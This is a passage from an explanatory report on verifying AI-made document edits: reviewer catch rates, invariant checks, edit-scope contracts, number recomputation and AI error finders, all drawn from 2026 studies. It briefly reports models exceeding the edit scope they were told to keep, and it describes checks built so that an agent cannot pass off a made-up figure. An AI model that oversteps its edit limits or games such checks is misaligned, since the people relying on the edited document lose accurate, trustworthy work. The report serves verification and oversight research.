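These figures are optimistic because half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, and people usually miss more errors when errors are rare. Tao and colleagues warn against treating their acceptance rates as estimates of ordinary use. A reviewer is also unlikely to put much thought into the 150th reason they write.

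Now suppose the reader has only 100 minutes, enough for about 400 quick decisions or 162 with reasons, and approves the remaining changes unread. In the table, the error rate is still 2% and the catch rates are still 35% and 59%.

| Edits | Wrong edits | Caught with quick decisions | Caught with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
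| 800 | 16 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

When review time is fixed, reviewers catch more errors with written reasons than without them in small batches, but fewer in batches of more than about 270 edits, because they don't get through all the edits. A careful procedure therefore helps least with large batches, which have the most errors to catch.

Asking for written reasons only where an error is likely or would do harm takes less time than asking for them on every edit. Suppose the reader writes reasons for 40 of 200 edits, such as those that change a number or remove a "not", and decides quickly on the other 160. This takes about 15 minutes longer than deciding quickly on all 200. If the 40 include three of the four errors, the reader catches 2.1 errors on average, compared with 1.4 when deciding quickly on every edit and 2.4 when writing reasons for every edit. If the 40 are no riskier than the rest,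 the reader spends the same extra 15 minutes but catches only 0.2 more errors than when deciding quickly on every edit.

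## Tests of automatic checks on what an edit must not change

A reader who doesn't have time to read 200 edits closely has to choose which ones to focus on, and software can make part of that choice. If someone asks an AI model to make a contract easier to read, the contract's sums, dates and exceptions should stay the same. A program can test this without understanding the contract.

Programmers use the word "invariant" for a property that must stay the same. To check invariants, someone first lists what the edit must not change. For a contract, the list might include figures, names, dates, quotations, citations, defined terms, words such as "not" and "except", and all text outside the passage the user wanted changed. A program then extracts the listed items from the old and new versions and compares them. If they differ, it blocks the edit or flags the difference for a reader.

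### A payment clause with two bad changes

Take a clause that a model has reworded to make it easier to read:

> Old: The Customer must pay each invoice within 30 days of receipt, except where it disputes the amount in good faith. Late payments bear interest at 4% a year under clause 9.2.
>
> New: On receiving an invoice, the Customer must pay it within 60 days. Under clause 9.2, late payments bear interest at four per cent a year.

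The program finds these items:

| Items on the list | Old clause | New clause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 30, 4% | 60 | 30 and 4% missing, 60 added |
| Negations and exceptions | except | none | "except" missing |
| Defined terms | Customer | Customer | No difference |
| Cross-references | clause 9.2 | clause 9.2 | No difference |

The number check catches the longer deadline. The check on negations and exceptions catches the lost exception, which the number check can't detect because the exception contained no number. The number check also flags the missing 4%, but this is a false alarm because the new clause gives the same rate in words.

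Converting number words to digits before the comparison would remove that false alarm. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, use similar rules to check AI rewrites of research papers, so that "Fig. 1" and "Figure 1" count as the same. People often realize they need such a rule only after a false alarm. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *ScientistCrew*, describe a check that flagged nine references as altered when an AI agent had only tidied details such as dashes and an accent. They changed the check to compare each reference's title, authors, year and other content instead of its exact text.

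The program caught the lost exception partly by luck. If the old contract had put the exception in a separate sentence, such as "Any amount disputed in good faith may be withheld", the model could have deleted that sentence without removing any item on the list. The program will also flag the change to 60 days even if the user asked for a longer deadline, unless the user adds that change to the permitted differences.

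Wang and colleagues built a system that tests, after an edit, whether each cross-reference in the edited text still has a target. It also lists the passages that depend on any key term that has changed, so if "Customer" were renamed "Client" in one clause, it would list the clauses that rely on that definition. For spreadsheets and other office files, *DocOps* (2026) checks that protected styles and worksheets outside the edit are intact. A person inspected 128 of its verdicts, which also covered whether the requested work was done, and agreed with 122. Of the other six, three were wrong passes and three were wrong failures.

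A check on quotations can expose errors that predate any AI edit. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) required every quantitative claim in its criteria to match a word-for-word quotation from the source. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed. One contradicted its source, and four overstated the evidence.

### Rewrites that keep every listed item

Yang and Wang's results show that checking an edit against a list of invariants can miss many changes in meaning. They asked GPT-6-Luna to make single paragraphs in 200 research papers more convincing to reviewers, while keeping every number, citation and heading and the strength of every claim. Of the 4,712 rewrites, 90.9% passed the invariant check, but only 70.5% also passed a second check, in which another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judged whether the meaning was the same.

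Despite the instructions, 9.1% of the rewrites altered a listed item, and a further 20.4% kept every listed item but failed on meaning. The second figure may be too high, because when Claude Opus 5.5 rechecked a sample of items from the study, GPT-6.1-Sol had rejected about 13% of those that Opus accepted. But GPT-6.1-Sol also missed some real changes. One of the researchers judged 13 of the 30 items that GPT-6.1-Sol had passed and Opus objected to as faulty.

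At these rates, the two checks would pass 141 of 200 edits and reject 59. Rejecting an edit does little harm when the aim was only better wording, because the software can restore the original paragraph and nobody has to read the failed version. Yang and Wang restored originals this way when they had the model polish whole papers. Restoring the original wouldn't work when the document needs the correction.

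Checking paragraph by paragraph also keeps the good edits when another paragraph fails. In a pilot, Yang and Wang tested 28 rewrites of whole papers, and all of them failed, for example because the model had presented an aim as an achievement. If each paragraph independently has a 70.5% chance of passing, a ten-paragraph rewrite has a 3% chance of passing in full (0.705¹⁰).

### Limiting where an edit may write

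The simplest rule is that an edit changes nothing outside the requested passage. Telling a model to follow this rule isn't enough. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) gave models the passages that people had edited in research abstracts and told them to stay within the same scope, but the models still made significantly larger edits than the people had.

*REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) enforces the limit with a program that the editing model can't override. Before each edit, the program installs a contract, which is a set of permissions for that edit. The contract specifies the version of the document it applies to, the files the model may change, the maximum number of changed lines, and the exact fragments that must remain. For one task, changing a paper's title, the contract allowed two changed lines in one file and protected the author's name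 and two section labels.

The model prepares its edit without saving it, and the program compares the result with the contract. The program saves the edit only if it complies and the document hasn't changed since the model read it. Without the second condition, a model that read the file at 9:00 and wrote it back at 10:00 could overwrite a paragraph that a co-author had revised at 9:30.

Users rarely want to write such a contract for every request, so one AI model drafts it from the instruction. In some versions, a second model reviews the draft. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on 30 editing tasks, with three models attempting each task twice. The researchers planted faults by altering the prepared edit or the document before the edit was saved.

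| How the edit reached the document | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Replacing a passage, no contract | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Merging with Git | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract drafted by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract drafted by one model, reviewed by another | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git, the standard software for combining changes that several people make to the same files, handled all 36 cases in which the only complication was another person's edit. But it checks only whether two sets of changes conflict, so it merged most of the other planted faults without flagging them.

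The two zeros for contracts show only that the program enforces its rules reliably, because the planted faults broke rules of the kind that contracts contain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that an edit is factually correct. In a later test, a model changed a phrase in a hidden comment instead of the heading that contained the same phrase. The edit stayed within its two-line limit, and the program accepted it.

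If a contract is too wide, such as one that covers a whole chapter and allows 50 changed lines, it can let through a wrong dose anywhere in the chapter along with the requested correction. Making the contract too narrow blocks the requested edit itself. In one test, the instruction was to replace a placeholder title, but the contract protected a longer piece of text that included the title. One model gave up, and another kept the old title in a comment and failed the task. Even with contracts that the researchers wrote by hand, models completed only 44 of 48 tasks, compared with 46 with contracts that models drafted, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

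Models also tend to draft contracts that are stricter than necessary. Only 24 of 48 drafts allowed the intended edit without needless restrictions, and a second model's review raised this to 31. Most of the extra restrictions did no harm, and the editing models still completed 46 of the 48 tasks. The risk is greater when one change makes another necessary. If a contract allows changes only to the dosing paragraph of a leaflet, it protects the dosing table on page nine from accidental changes but also stops the model from updating the table to match.

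### Recomputing each number

Comparing two versions is no help with a number that the old version didn't contain, or with an old number that was already wrong. For research papers, Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, check numbers against the data instead. An AI agent that adds or changes a number must also write a recipe, a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw results. A program reruns the recipe after the edit. If the recipe gives r and the paper prints v with d decimal places, the number passes when

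|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d).

For example, if the recipe gives 81.8421, a printed 81.8 passes because it differs by less than 0.05, while a printed 84.8 fails. The recipe must read a data file that hasn't changed since the session began, and the recipe can't contain the printed number, so an agent can't justify a figure by typing it into either one.

To find out when the check should run, Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 drafts, up to six in each. Most of the errors made the paper's own method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised every draft in response to an AI review, under several arrangements:

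| Arrangement | Errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Check available if the agent ran it | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals without a check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit by a stronger model at the end | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| Automatic check, message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic check, failing edits refused | 0 | 19.9 |

The random refusals tested whether an agent finds errors simply because a refusal makes it look again. The agent found few errors this way, so the improvement came from the check itself. Refusing a bad edit worked no better than sending a message with the right value, and took more than twice as many turns. Sonnet corrected the flattering errors even when it was instructed to keep the headline results at least as favourable as before.

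The optional check used the same code and rules as the automatic one but did little better than no check. One likely reason is that a wrong number looks like any other, so the agent has no cue to test it. This is a guess, because Nguyen and Bagci didn't record whether the agents ran the check. Other models did better with the optional check. Claude Haiku 5.5 left about one error in seven and Claude Opus 5.5 left none, but both took at least five times as many turns as Sonnet, and neither was tested without the check. People leave many optional checks unused, as InkSync's users did.

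An automatic check only helps if it runs. In early versions of PaperAnchor, a check that timed out did nothing, which looked the same as a pass. Logging every check would reveal these timeouts.

The perfect scores also come from favourable conditions, because every planted error replaced a number that had a working recipe. In a sample of 300 numbers that agents had written in ordinary revisions, the check caught 12 of the 13 errors that two AI auditors agreed on, but it also flagged 24 of 193 correct numbers. People then recalculated 122 of the 300 by hand and found 16 errors, of which the check had caught 14. It missed the other two because their recipes calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. For example, one recipe counted 14 data series, but the right count was 12 because two were variants of others.

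The same approach suits any figure that follows from other figures, such as an invoice total or a percentage in a report. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes simple programs that test, for instance, whether patient counts add up and whether cited papers exist. The programs caught all 27 planted defects with no false alarms on clean test files, while an AI reviewer caught 11. The comparison favours the programs, because the researchers wrote them with such defects in mind, and many of the defects the AI missed were in code or reference lists and didn't show in the prose. A 30-day payment deadline doesn't follow from other data, so it can be checked only against the old contract or a record of what the parties agreed.

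### AI models as error finders

Simple programs can't judge whether a conclusion follows from its evidence, so many people ask a second AI model to look for errors. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of 100 planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covered eight subject areas and, according to Litvak, had a best result of 71.6%.

These catch rates are well above those of most people in experiments with planted errors, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, of which only about seven concerned a planted error. Some of the rest may have identified real faults in the original papers. A reader who spent a minute on each comment would still need most of an hour per paper. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, whereas combining the results of all the systems raised the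 total to 93, so a second check is more useful if a different model does it.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* did measure false alarms, and found rates below 10% for most of its 12 systems. It also shows how much the instructions matter. On 15 astrophysics papers with 177 planted errors, three models received either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or detailed instructions on what to check:

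| Model | Errors found, short request | Errors found, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found a similar benefit with two older models and 145 planted errors. The detection rate rose from 12.1% to 22.2% when the prompt told the models to verify details, such as whether the numbers in the abstract matched the results. Those rates are out of date, but the gain fits the results for Gemini and Claude. GPT-5.5 hardly benefited, perhaps because it already checked such details without being told.

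Tools for checking can also help models catch more errors. With the same detailed instructions, Claude found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers from a single reading and 91% when it could also run code. A system that had to fetch and read the cited papers caught 47% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning papers, possibly because the models had already learned that literature.

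### Finding what is missing

The seven omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test included one paper's statements about registering the study in advance and reporting every measure. The systems were given only the edited version, which gave no sign that sentences were missing.

An ordinary diff against the original would have shown the deletions immediately. Asking a model to make the comparison is less reliable. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models received both versions of a text and still often failed to identify what was missing. It is safer to have a program find the deletions and then ask a model or a person whether they matter.

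Seeing the original also helps AI reviewers judge altered text. In Nguyen and Bagci's experiments, AI reviewers who read a paper with five wrong numbers usually quoted at least one of them, but lowered the paper's score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. In a pilot where AI judges saw the clean and altered versions together, they preferred the clean one in 88% to 94% of comparisons.

A diff is much less useful after a full rewrite, when it marks almost every sentence as deleted and replaced. A check then has to establish whether each fact survives somewhere in the new wording. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a similar problem, in which AI judges compared a doctor's notes with the transcript of the consultation. They measured how often a judge scored a faulty note below a correct version of the same note, where guessing would give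 50%. Eight judge designs did so 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission.

The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This replaces the vague question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones, much like an invariant check whose list the model writes itself. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If 20 of 100 notes had an omission, the second version would flag about seven of them and five of the other 80, and would miss about 13 notes with omissions.

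The method might work better on edits, because an edit for style should keep every fact, whereas a doctor's note properly leaves out much of the conversation and the judge has to decide which facts belong in it. But Fox and colleagues found that both versions failed when a fact was missing from one part of the note but still appeared in another. For instance, a finding might be dropped from the examination section while the diagnosis still mentions it. In a contract, a similar check could miss an exception that the edit deleted from the payment clause if a summary at the front still mentioned it.

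### What no list covers

An edit can also change the meaning of a clause without removing anything from it. Suppose the Customer has 30 days to pay and the Supplier has 10 days to answer a dispute. A program that only counts numbers would miss a swap of the two deadlines, because the text would still contain one 30 and one 10. Comparing the numbers in order would catch the swap, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever an edit harmlessly reordered two sentences. Neither method would catch a change from "within 30 days of receipt" to "within 30 days of the invoice date", which could shorten the time to pay by a week.

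Longer lists help, but an AI checker can do worse with an incomplete list than with no list. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models whether answers cited technical standards that newer ones had replaced. Working from the texts alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. It caught only one when it could use a record of replacements from which the researchers had removed those 24 entries. Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four, but also brought back some false alarms.

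The same problem appeared when people audited five AI-written papers for the ScientistCrew study. They found only one wrong number among 618, but five sentences that claimed more than the research supported. One sentence referred to "linear classifiers" when the study had tested a single type. An AI auditor had approved this wording in ScientistCrew's paper because it matched an entry on a list of supported claims. When Nguyen and Bagci had the auditor also list what each study had not tested, it caught four of the five sentences, up from three. They wrote the new rules after seeing those sentences, so the improvement may be smaller on other papers.

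### What is left for the reader

Someone who knows the document has to list what the edit must not change, and the model making the edit shouldn't be able to remove items from that list. The reader then has to decide whether each flagged change is right, because a program can report that 30 became 60 but not whether the parties agreed to it. Recomputed figures need a different check. For these, PaperAnchor keeps a one-line description of what each recipe calculates, which a co-author can compare with the sentence in the paper.

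Edits that raise no flag still need reading if a mistake could do harm. One of the researchers in Yang and Wang's study read 20 rewrites that had passed both automatic checks and found nothing wrong, but with a sample that small, the true fault rate could be as high as 14%. At that rate, about 20 of the 141 edits that would pass in a batch of 200 would be faulty.

The reader can, however, spend less time on what the program has already compared. In the payment clause, the reader has little need to recheck the spelling of "Customer" or the clause number, and can better use the time to check when the 30 days begin, who has to pay, and what happens if the invoice is wrong.
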